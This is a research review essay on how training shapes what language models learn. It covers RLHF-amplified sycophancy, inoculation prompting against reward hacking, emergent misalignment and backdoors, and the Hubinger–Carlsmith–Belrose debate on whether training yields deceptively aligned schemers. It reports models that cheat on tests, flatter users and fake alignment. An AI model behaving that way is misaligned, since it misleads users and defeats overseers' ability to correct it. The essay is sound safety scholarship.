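Sycophancy is the feature for which researchers have worked out most fully how biased feedback would affect a language model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) An answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it, and only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can make the reward model favor one group over the other. They summarize these comparisons by

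$$B=\text{average of }\ln\frac{P(\text{agreeing}\succ\text{correcting})}{P(\text{correcting}\succ\text{agreeing})}$$

If the raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, the learned reward favors agreement on average exactly when *B* is positive. The result can differ from the majority preference. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The nine pairs contribute 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.6, so *B* is slightly negative and the reward favors correction.

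Optimization then enlarges any gap in the reward. In the idealized version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(β*r*) and rescales, where β is the strength of optimization. If the original model agrees with the user a share *p* of the time, and every agreeing answer leads by Δ, the new share is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}+1-p}$$

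With *p* = 20% and Δ = 1, the share rises to 40% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2. A model that initially agrees with false beliefs only 0.1% of the time would still do so less than 1% of the time at β = 2, so a biased reward can have little effect on a model that is confident in its knowledge.

To test this, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

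Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes from people's preferences and not from a failure of reward modeling. Their theory can't establish this because it assumes unlimited data and a fully flexible model, which leave no ambiguity for an inductive bias to resolve. Their experiment measured how reward models scored answers, but not how the original raters had compared such answers. The experiment is good evidence that a reward gap changes behavior in the predicted direction, but weaker evidence about the source of the gap.

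They also conjecture that people who write a prompt and then rate the answers may prefer agreement because they hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. If so, data from independent raters should produce less sycophantic reward models.

The researchers suggest that their analysis supports replacing human raters with AI feedback or explicit rules. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about AI feedback, because the three commercial language models they used as judges preferred the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

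### Which comparisons a dataset needs

Whether feedback is ambiguous depends on which answers raters compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. For any two scoring rules *f* and *g* that the model could learn, it compares how much they differ on the training comparisons with how much they differ on the test answers, and takes the worst case:

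$$\lambda=\min_{f,g}\;\frac{\text{average of }(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\text{ over the training comparisons}}{\text{variance of }(f-g)\text{ over the test answers}}$$

Δ*f* is the difference between the scores that *f* gives to the two answers in a comparison.

Suppose *f* gives 1 point to correct answers and *g* gives 1 point to long ones. If every comparison pairs a long correct answer with a short wrong one, Δ*f* and Δ*g* are both 1, and the connectivity is 0. More such comparisons would not distinguish the rules. Now suppose a share *p* of the comparisons pair a short correct answer with a long wrong one. On these, Δ*f* is 1 and Δ*g* is −1, so the squared difference is 4 and the average over all comparisons is 4*p*. If the test answers are spread evenly over the four combinations of length and correctness, the variance is 0.5 and the ratio is 8*p*. The ratio is therefore 0.08 with 1% counterexamples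 and 0.8 with 10%.

Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in a learned reward. The limit is proportional to 1/λ and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons. In this example, the limit stays the same as long as *p*√*n* does, so a dataset ten times as large would need about 3.2 times as many counterexamples to keep the same limit. This corresponds to an exponent of 0.5 in the power law proposed earlier for counterexample thresholds. A real model may need far fewer counterexamples, because the limit covers the worst case.

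In experiments with artificial data, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. The researchers also trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general-purpose questions from UltraFeedback, one of the four.

| Training dataset | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average score gap | Accuracy |
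|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF emphasize safety and have few comparisons relevant to general questions. SHP has the highest connectivity but smaller score gaps between good and bad answers, so a small error can more easily reverse their order. The test labels came from another reward model, so any bias in that model counted as correct.

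Connectivity depends on which answers raters compared, not on which they preferred, so it can show a developer that feedback is ambiguous but not that it is biased.

### A test that separates biased from ambiguous feedback

A developer whose reward model overrates long answers needs to know the cause, because the remedy is better raters if the labels are biased and more varied comparisons if the data are ambiguous. Researchers could find the cause by retraining the model on questions whose answers they can verify, such as math problems. Raters who can't see the verified solutions would compare long and short answers, some correct and some wrong. The researchers would then train one reward model on all the comparisons and another only on those in which the longer answer is correct.

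If biased raters caused the preference for length, it should weaken or disappear in the second model, which never trained on their mistaken choices. If the preference remains as strong, ambiguous feedback and the model's inductive bias are enough to produce it. The second training set should also include ties between two short correct answers and between two long wrong ones, so that it covers all four kinds of answer without favoring either rule. A third model could train only on comparisons in which the shorter answer is correct, as in the GENIES length test. If this model prefers short answers, it readily uses length in either direction. If it still prefers long ones, that preference didn't come from the comparisons.

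When both causes are present, the score gap can show how much each contributes. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally correct answers 55% of the time, which corresponds to a score lead of 0.2. If the reward model gives the longer answer an average lead of 1.2, raters' taste accounts for about 0.2 and the remaining 1.0 must have another source. The retraining comparison can then show whether the remaining gap persists without the raters' mistakes. Each training set would need many random seeds, as in the experiments on syntax and mazes.

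## Whether stating the intended rule can replace counterexamples

A counterexample needs a correct label on a case where two rules disagree, and for some questions nobody can supply that label. A developer may still be able to describe the unwanted behavior or name the feature the model should use. If neither works, the developer can try to change the model's internal computations during training so that it can't rely on the unwanted feature.

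### Asking for the unwanted behavior

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds to the training prompts an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, and leaves the training answers unchanged. The developer removes the instruction after training. The model should then have learned to behave that way only when asked.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this on restaurant reviews in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to rate the sentiment of each review from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance was rated 3 or 4, and every other review was rated 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this relation, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. The inoculation instruction described the shortcut, for example "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

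The best of the six instructions they tried recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Even the worst did much better than training normally and adding a corrective instruction only at test time. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance did much worse. In a second version, every review that mentioned food had a high rating and the prompts no longer listed the topics of each review. Inoculation again beat all the alternatives.

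The researchers also trained Qwen 2 7B, a pretrained model without instruction training, on Python problems whose solutions all cheated by returning the value the visible test expected. They counted a solution as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. With two of the four inoculation instructions, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, presumably because it still learned from the cheating solutions to write valid code and follow the prompt. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write any C#, worked much less well.

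In a third task, the user's proposed answer to a math problem was always right in training, so the model could learn to agree with users whether or not they were right. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this sycophancy, but it was much less effective with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Most instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement. In preliminary runs, inoculation seemed to weaken as training got longer. Two of the six models became more likely to misbehave when asked to.

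### Why a request can prevent a habit

Wichers and colleagues explain the effect by how much is left to learn. Suppose a trait has level *T*\* in the training answers. If the instruction already brings the model close to that level, training has little reason to change the model. They write the change in the trait on ordinary prompts as

$$\Delta T_{\text{ordinary}} = k\,(T^* - T_{\text{request}})$$

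where *T*<sub>request</sub> is the trait's level before training when the prompt includes the instruction, and *k* is the share of the learned change that carries over to prompts without it.

For example, a model might cheat at a level of 5 out of 100 on ordinary prompts, and the training answers might be at 100. If the instruction raises cheating to 80 and *k* is 0.9, training adds 0.9 × 20 = 18 points, so cheating on ordinary prompts ends at 23. An irrelevant instruction leaves cheating at 5, so training adds 0.9 × 95, or about 86 points, and cheating on ordinary prompts ends at about 91.

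The formula suggests choosing the instruction that brings out the most unwanted behavior before training. In four of five cases, the amount of unwanted behavior an instruction brought out correlated with how well it worked (0.57 to 0.90). The fifth case is hard to reconcile with the formula, because inoculation worked on Qwen 2 even though no instruction made the model cheat before training.

The formula also predicts that asking for an unwanted trait during training can keep the model from learning the intended one. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, the training answers were both playful and brief, and asking for brevity let the model learn playfulness alone. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy, because playful answers already tended to be empathetic. Inoculation may therefore work poorly when the model associates the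 intended behavior with the unwanted one.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether the instruction works through its meaning. They trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English and often still used capitals. They also taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then inoculated it against Spanish. The equivalent prompt for Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

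### When the behavior comes back

Tan and colleagues also inoculated against emergent misalignment. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced it for three datasets, including one that contained only unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset. But a system prompt about the security of the model's code could bring back the broad misalignment.

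*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a reason. In Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that most strongly brought back an inoculated behavior also produced internal states similar to those during inoculated training. This is a correlation measured on two behaviors. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented marker in the instruction so that ordinary language would not trigger the behavior. The behavior still appeared under prompts without the marker, and often under prompts that negated the instruction.

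Part of the benefit may come from using a fixed training prompt, regardless of its meaning. A model can tie everything it learns to that prompt, including the wanted behavior, and then show less of it when the prompt is missing. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of inoculation's effect to this. A forum post, *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, examines seven setups and warns that researchers can misread their results for this reason. Comparing inoculation with an unrelated fixed instruction helps separate the two effects. Both 2025 papers made this comparison, and the unrelated instructions did much worse, so meaning mattered in those experiments.

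Neither 2025 paper tested reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny later used inoculation to keep broad misalignment low in models that learned to cheat, but *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes inoculation's protection against the cheating itself as only partial. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests that this is because the instruction recommends cheating on every task, so the model can earn the same reward by ignoring the instruction and always cheating. The post proposes that, before reinforcement learning begins, developers give the model a mild motive to score well on the current task. They could later satisfy that motive by promising full marks whatever the model does. The post gives no experimental results for this proposal.

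*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) combined inoculation with a 5% subset of clean examples, repeated to fill 25% of training positions. Averaged over six setups, the models showed less of the unwanted behavior and kept more of the wanted behavior than with inoculation alone. If the clean examples show the wanted behavior without the unwanted one, they are counterexamples, so this result supports using instructions to reduce how many are needed.

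### Naming the intended feature

The August 2026 study of feature strength used training prompts that stated the intended rule instead of the unwanted one. One prompt, for example, told a classifier to sort passages by how many specific figures they contain and to ignore everything else. The study compared the result with training under a prompt with the same structure that named no feature.

Naming a feature moved the fine-tuned classifier toward it in the large majority of 1,326 conditions. It usually did so even when the classifier had favored a competing feature, which is the case that matters to a developer. Naming some of the strongest features moved the classifier away from them, perhaps because they had little room to gain. In a larger, 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked even for lying, one of the weakest features.

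Naming the intended feature can shift a classifier toward it without changing which feature the classifier favors. Suppose a classifier favors emotional tone over lying by 8 in log-odds, and naming lying reduces that gap by 3. The remaining gap of 5 leaves odds of about 150 to 1 in favor of tone. Naming is therefore most likely to be enough when the two features are already close in strength.

The instruction changed the model's answers but barely changed the results of linear probes, even though the model read it before the passage. These probes use the model's representation of the passage, which the instruction hardly changed. A developer who monitors a model with probes therefore can't rely on an instruction to determine which feature the probes detect.

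### Removing a direction during training

Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It removes an unwanted concept from the model's activations while training continues. If **u** is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, the method replaces each activation **h** with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

With **h** = (3, 4) and **u** = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Training can't reduce the model's errors by using the first component, so the model has to fit the examples another way.

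The developer must first find **u**. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object that this requires labels for the unwanted concept, when developers often don't know in advance what the concept will be. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* obtained its directions from the original model, before any fine-tuning. It computed them from the difference in the model's activations on the same responses under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. This needs no misaligned model, but the developer has to know which trait to contrast. Removing these directions during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior it was trained on. If the developer had wanted that narrow behavior, the method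 would have removed it along with the broad misalignment.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) compares a model from before fine-tuning with a misaligned version and automatically searches for internal features that cause the misalignment, so developers don't have to name the concept in advance. They still have to recognize that a model is misaligned before they can make this comparison.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to do without any description of the unwanted factor. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest single pattern in how each weight matrix changed. It then discards that model and trains again from the start. At each step it removes the part of the gradient *g* (the change that training would make to the weights) that follows the pattern:

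$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\,uv^{\top}\rangle\,uv^{\top}$$

Here *u* and *v* are the output and input directions of the pattern. Unlike concept ablation, GRASP leaves the model's existing use of the concept alone and only stops training from adding to it.

This works if the strongest pattern is the unwanted one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the unwanted factor pushes the weights the same way in every example, while the task requires many different changes. Let *R* be the size of the unwanted push divided by the size of the task's average push, and let *r* be roughly the number of different changes the task requires. They prove that the match between the pattern found and the unwanted factor, where 1 is perfect, is at least

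$$1-\frac{2}{R\sqrt{r}}-\text{noise}$$

The noise term shrinks as the training set grows. Without that term, the bound is 0.96 when *R* = 10 and *r* = 25. When *R* = 1 and *r* = 4, the bound is 0 and so provides no guarantee.

In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth. It also more than halved the political drift caused by training on financial advice from a right-leaning set of Reddit posts.

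In the persona-subspace study, by contrast, removing the persona from the gradients made almost no difference (26.6% of answers were misaligned, against 26.7% without the removal). One study derived its directions from the weight changes of an earlier run and the other from activations, and they used different models. Testing both kinds of direction on one model would show whether the kind of direction explains the disagreement.

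### What each method must know

| Method | What the developer must supply | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | Correct labels where the rules disagree | Too few, or the wrong kind |
| Naming the intended feature | A description of the intended rule | The competing feature is much stronger |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted behavior | Poor wording, or the behavior returns under related prompts |
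| Concept ablation | A direction for the unwanted concept | It removes something the task needs |
| *BLOCK-EM* | A model that visibly misbehaves | Nobody has noticed the misbehavior |
| GRASP | No description of the competing rule | The strongest pattern is the intended rule |

Naming the intended feature is the only instruction-based approach that works without knowledge of the competing rule. However, the developer must be able to state the intended rule precisely, and "answer correctly" may give a model little guidance on questions that nobody can check. Minimax-regret training also needs no description of the proxy goal, but it needs a correct reward on levels that expose that goal. The best GENIES tuning method needed no description either, but it achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement.

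Inoculation can work with a somewhat vague description. Tan and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model misbehave. An instruction that mentioned unusual behavior in response to an unusual token largely disabled the backdoor, though it identified neither the behavior nor the trigger. An instruction that mentioned only unusual behavior was much less effective, so a developer would still have to suspect a backdoor to write the more effective instruction.

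Some behaviors are also hard to bring out with instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its instructions often failed to bring out harmful behavior, possibly because safety training made the model refuse. The instructions also worked poorly for three traits chosen because prompts rarely bring them out. A subtle competing rule may be like those traits, since a model can follow a rule in its answers without being able to act on a description of it.

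GRASP comes closest to handling a rule that nobody has identified. But if the model would have learned the intended rule anyway, the strongest pattern could be that rule, and removing it could push the model toward the competing one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that developers inspect the pattern and decide whether to remove it, which requires some idea of which rule is unwanted.

### A test with hidden competing rules

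In all these experiments, the researchers knew which unwanted behavior to measure. A better test would hide it from the people who apply the method. One team would build 60 datasets, each with an intended rule and a different competing rule, and confirm that ordinary training produces the competing one. A second team would receive only the data and a description of the task, and would train models using the method. The first team would then score those models on counterexamples that the second team had not seen.

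The test could draw partly on Ye and colleagues' datasets, because machine-learning researchers did little better than chance at spotting their side effects. It should also include datasets on which ordinary training already produces the intended rule, because a method that removes whatever is strongest would do harm there. The first team could measure each success by how many counterexamples ordinary training would need to match it, which would show how many labels the method saves.

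If a method succeeded on all 60 datasets, its true failure rate on similar datasets would probably be below 5%. That estimate wouldn't cover kinds of competing rules that the first team hadn't thought to plant. Researchers could partly check how the method handles these by applying it to old datasets whose shortcuts were discovered only years later, such as the word overlap that misled BERT, as long as nobody had used those shortcuts to develop the method.

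## Whether syntax results predict how learned objectives generalize

Researchers have measured models' preferences most carefully in grammar, but developers need to know what an AI will pursue in situations where nobody has tested it. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger makes this kind of inference from a classifier that learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. When the colors are swapped, he says, the classifier always sorts by color, because training favors that rule. He then asks whether training an AI that behaves well throughout favors one that has the intended goal or one that only acts as if it does.

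Carrying results about grammar over to goals requires four premises:

1. A model that learns a goal faces the same kind of choice as a model that learns a grammatical rule.
2. The model's preference is stable from one task to another.
3. Goals behave like other features.
4. The experimenter knows which rules are competing.

### The same kind of choice

In both grammar learning and objective learning, training data can fit more than one rule. A sentence with one auxiliary doesn't show which auxiliary to move, just as a game level with the coin at the far end doesn't show whether to seek the coin or the wall. In the grammar experiments, the competing rules fit the ambiguous examples equally well. In real training, however, biased raters or faulty tests can reward the competing rule more than the intended one, and a model's learning that rule is then not evidence about its inductive bias. The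 grammar results can therefore apply only where feedback is accurate but incomplete.

Another difference is that most of the small networks in the syntax experiments had to learn both rules starting from random weights, while a language model trained on human feedback has already learned many features and characters from its pretraining text. The experiments that fine-tuned pretrained models on grammar are therefore a closer match to training on human feedback.

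The largest difference is that a model with a learned objective may know it is in training. A counterexample works because a model that follows the wrong rule gives the wrong answer. An AI with a hidden aim could recognize the test and answer correctly every time, so counterexamples would neither expose nor correct the aim. Hubinger's argument takes this possibility into account. He assumes that training eventually includes enough varied situations to rule out simple proxies, such as running to the right in CoinRun, and asks which of the remaining goals the model will have.

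Those goals would lead to different behavior only in a situation where the AI could get away with misbehaving. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". The developer has to secure good behavior on dangerous inputs by training and testing on safe ones, and can't try again after a catastrophe. He adds that the set of safe inputs shrinks as AIs become more capable. For example, talking to people might be harmless for one AI and dangerous for another that is very good at manipulation.

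### Stability from task to task

The evidence for a stable preference is weak even within grammar. The recurrent network that most often followed the hierarchical rule in McCoy and colleagues' question task, by moving the main auxiliary, followed the linear rule almost every time in their tense task. Ahuja and colleagues' language models favored the hierarchical rule on all five tasks, but these tasks all concerned sentence structure. Changing the training time or the random seed can also reverse which rule a model learns on a single task.

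A model's preference may not hold even when only the vocabulary changes. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' small model, most of the gain disappeared when every word had a new code. A preference that depends on particular words would be a poor basis for predicting whether a model will be honest.

Hubinger's color example has the same problem. Game-playing agents did not always prefer color to shape, and some of their choices depended on the random seed.

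Models' preferences for one rule over another seem to carry over better between models than between tasks. The ranking of feature strengths was similar in language models from several developers, and the accuracy of small reward models on the GENIES shifts predicted the accuracy of larger ones. A developer could therefore use a small model to predict which of two rules a larger one will choose, as long as the pair of rules is the same for both. Results for one pair can predict results for another only if researchers have already measured the features involved.

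### Whether goals behave like other features

Some results from agents support treating goals as features. Cruz and colleagues found that how easily a language model can detect a feature predicts whether it learns to rely on that feature, in training on rewards as well as on labels. Brown and Young predicted most of their agents' choices by adding up values for color and shape.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, distinguish two philosophical views of what a goal is. According to goal realism, a goal is a separate part of the AI that causes its behavior, like a slot that could hold any aim. According to goal reductionism, which they favor, an AI learns many habits that depend on context, and "goal" is a convenient summary of its behavior. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a separate slot, because a system that can serve any goal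 must store information irrelevant to its current one.

Two-rule experiments measure what matters if a goal is nothing more than patterns of behavior, as reductionism holds, but under realism two AIs could behave alike in every experiment and still have different goals.

The evidence on actual models is mixed. In CoinRun, the part of the agent that chose moves and the part that estimated reward learned different proxies, which is hard to reconcile with the agent storing its goal in one place. However, Mini and colleagues could often redirect a maze-solving mouse by changing one number in its network, so its target was at least partly separable from its skill at reaching it. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, language models changed their coding style after they read about what a grader rewards. Measuring the strength of particular features would not reveal that a model like this takes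 its goal from a description.

Errors in goals may also be more likely than errors in skills to persist after training. If a model has learned a faulty rule for converting dates, its schedules will be wrong, and a capable model can notice and correct the rule. But a model that has learned to value flattery has no comparable reason to remove that value, because it doesn't make any calculation fail.

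### Knowing the competing rules

The designer of a grammar experiment specifies both rules. In practice, developers usually discover a competing rule after a model has followed it, as with BERT's reliance on word overlap. Even in Ye and colleagues' small datasets, machine-learning researchers did little better than chance at spotting the side effect.

Belrose and Pope discuss an extreme version of this problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, and in its environment the small black dots it sees are usually flies. Snapping at flies and snapping at black dots feed the frog equally well, so natural selection can't favor one aim over the other. However varied the environment is, someone can always invent another aim that fits.

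Following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, Belrose and Pope answer that a frog has no aim that precise, because selection only has to produce animals that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This answer works for situations like the ones that shaped the frog, but it helps less with a model in a new setting, where the two descriptions can imply different behavior.

Predictions based on pairs of rules are also less reliable with many candidate rules, as the August 2026 study of feature strength found when six features competed at once.

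### What could carry over

A preference for hierarchical over linear rules has no obvious implication for which goals a model learns. If the hierarchical rule is treated as what the designer meant and the linear rule as a surface shortcut, larger models might come to favor the goals developers intend, because more pretraining made models favor grammatical features over surface ones. The GENIES results count against this, since larger reward models were no more accurate on the shifts that probe for particular mistakes. Almost every English sentence contains some evidence that grammar depends on phrases, but text probably contains much less evidence that an AI should give a correct answer when its raters would prefer a wrong one.

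The principle that models rely on easy features unless counterexamples outweigh them has more support. It has held, with exceptions, for grammar, film reviews, text classifiers and small reward models. Cruz and colleagues think similar biases may affect training with human or AI feedback, but they warn against assuming this for the most capable models. The principle does not specify which features are easy, so researchers have to measure that in the model they are studying.

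The experimental method carries over best from syntax to learned objectives. Researchers studying mazes, reward models and reward-seeking have used the same basic design as the grammar experiments, and competence checks and repeated runs with different seeds are just as useful there. The method stops working when a model can tell that it is being tested and has a reason to hide its preference.

### Hubinger's case for scheming

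The best-known attempt to predict an AI's goals from inductive bias concerns schemers, models that behave well in training to serve another goal. In his talk, Hubinger argues that training produces schemers by default. He considers two accounts of how training works, because he thinks researchers understand inductive bias too poorly to choose between them.

On the first account, the outcome depends on the path training takes. A model starts with rough proxies for what its developers want. It also learns about the world, and eventually about how its own training works. Improving the proxies brings diminishing gains, so the model comes to understand the intended goal better than its proxies capture it. Training then improves performance by connecting that understanding to the model's actions. Hubinger compares three kinds of model that could result.

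| Model | Why it behaves well | Obstacle on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | It has exactly the intended goal | Its proxies must become perfect before it understands its training |
| Corrigibly aligned | It finds out what a particular source wants and does that | Training must identify exactly the right source |
| Deceptively aligned | It has a long-term goal and expects good behavior to serve it | Its proxies must become long-term goals |

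He illustrates the middle row with a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. This usually works, but a duckling that hatches in front of a person follows the person, and training would have to correct every such mistake. Deceptive alignment requires only that the model come to care about something far into the future, such as gold coins. It then has a reason to use everything it knows about what its developers want, so it performs as well as its knowledge allows, and training no longer pushes its goal to change.

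On the second account, to which Hubinger leans slightly, training finds much the same solution whatever the path, and mostly prefers algorithms that are simple and fast. He treats a model as three parts and adds up the length of their descriptions:

$$K(\text{model}) = K(\text{knowledge of the world}) + K(\text{planning}) + K(\text{goal})$$

All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ only in their goals. An internally aligned model's goal must specify everything its developers want. A schemer can have the simplest long-term goal available, and the description of that goal doesn't get longer when the developers want something more complicated. Hubinger also makes a counting argument that there is essentially one way to have exactly the intended goal but a huge number of ways to be a schemer. He concedes that schemers are slower, because they must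 work out on each task that behaving well serves their aim.

### How much simpler a schemer would be

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith doubts that the advantage in simplicity is large. He objects that "simple" has several meanings. Hubinger measures the length of a program that does what the network does, but that length depends on the programming language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses. He also warns against calling a hypothesis simple merely because it is probable, since simplicity then can't explain why it is probable.

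He estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by leaving honesty out of its goal. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to store 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the model.

The real saving in parameters should be much smaller, because a schemer has to understand honesty too in order to fake it. The saving depends on how many parameters it takes to point to a concept the model already has. With 2⁵⁰ concepts, roughly a thousand trillion, an efficient encoding needs 50 bits on average to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, the intended goal would need at most about 50 extra parameters, or one part in 20 billion of the model. Schemers might also need extra parameters to reason about when to misbehave, which would offset some of the saving.

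Whether 50 parameters matter depends on why training favors simple solutions. Carlsmith is most convinced by the explanation that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses that raise the reward, in which case 50 parameters would make almost no difference. But if training resembles a random draw in which each extra bit halves a solution's probability, a solution that needs 50 fewer bits is 2⁵⁰ times as likely.

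Carlsmith also notes that if training strongly favors simple goals and the path it takes doesn't affect the outcome, a schemer should end up with the simplest long-term goal, perhaps maximizing hydrogen, even if its training was entirely about gold coins. He is skeptical of this prediction. One could reply that models more easily adopt goals that came up in training, but that would also favor the intended goal.

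This discussion is part of his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, which describes two counting arguments. In the strict version, many goals can lead to scheming and few lead to honest good behavior, so training should select a schemer, other things being equal. In the hazy version, which he finds more convincing, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless we have reason to think training avoids it. He admits that this version isn't especially principled.

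### A parallel argument about memorization

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize at all. Their example is a network trained on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get those 992 right is 19,999 raised to the power of 99,999,008, and almost all of them get nearly every other problem wrong. Judging by this count, we should expect the network to memorize its training data, but in practice such networks learn to add.

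Researchers can deliberately produce networks that generalize badly. In one experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, networks with nearly perfect training accuracy scored below 53% on new cases, where guessing scores 50%. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5%, although many of the bad networks were close to it.

They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should get equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. Its results depend on how one divides the possibilities. Applying it to the two sides of a tossed coin gives each side equal probability, but applying it to every angle at which the coin could come to rest implies that the coin will regularly balance on its edge.

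They also think known inductive biases are evidence against scheming. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to learn. Networks also tend to change their output only slightly when the input changes slightly, but a schemer would have to change its behavior sharply after a subtle sign that it could escape. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

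### Counting programs instead of functions

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger replied that a sound counting argument counts the ways to implement each function, and that simple functions have more of them. For example, in a network with 20 bits of memory, a general rule for addition might take 6 bits. The other 14 could take any value without affecting the answers, which gives 16,384 settings. Memorizing the training answers might take 15 bits, and the remaining 5 would determine what the network does elsewhere, which gives 32 settings, each a different function. The memorizing functions outnumber the general rule 32 to 1, but a random draw among settings that fit the training data would nearly always pick the general rule.

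The counting argument and the simplicity argument then become the same. This answers the objection from the addition example, but the case for expecting scheming now depends on whether schemers are simpler for a neural network, which Carlsmith questions. Belrose and Pope's side responded that this reasoning about programs has not been shown to apply to neural networks.

Another exchange concerned CoinRun, where randomizing the coin's position in about 2% of levels largely stopped the agents from running past it. One commenter argued that countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels, yet the agents learned to seek the coin. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that CoinRun agents can't scheme. He argued that for an AI that can, every goal fits the training data, because behaving well for now would help it achieve any of them. He accepts that counting arguments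 are negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out scheming.

Belrose and Pope's criticisms also mostly don't apply to Hubinger's argument about the path of training, which depends on the order in which a model learns things and involves no counting. Their doubts about goal slots apply only partly. Hubinger's argument works most easily if the model has a distinct goal that training can extend, but a set of habits could also become more concerned with the long term.

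*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a May 2026 forum post, takes a middle position using an analogy with Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circle, 1/2 if it crosses a radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. The answer depends on how the chord is chosen, and likewise the share of possible AIs with good goals depends on how training selects them.

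The post's writer gives an example from biology in the comments. Very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution has produced legs many times. He accepts that counting arguments are some evidence, but thinks they should be given less weight the further they are from how systems are trained.

### What two-rule experiments add

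The experiments support Belrose and Pope's objection to counting functions. A vast number of functions fit the question-formation data, yet in Qin and colleagues' main experiments every run that settled followed either the hierarchical or the linear rule. The experiments don't support Belrose and Pope's further claim that deep learning strongly favors the generalizations people want, because many runs learned a rule that was general but wrong. Belrose and Pope argue that deep learning would have no economic value without this preference, but critics pointed out that developers collect better data when a model generalizes badly, so the economic success of deep learning partly reflects their corrections. Developers can't use the same trial and error on the dangerous inputs that Carlsmith describes.

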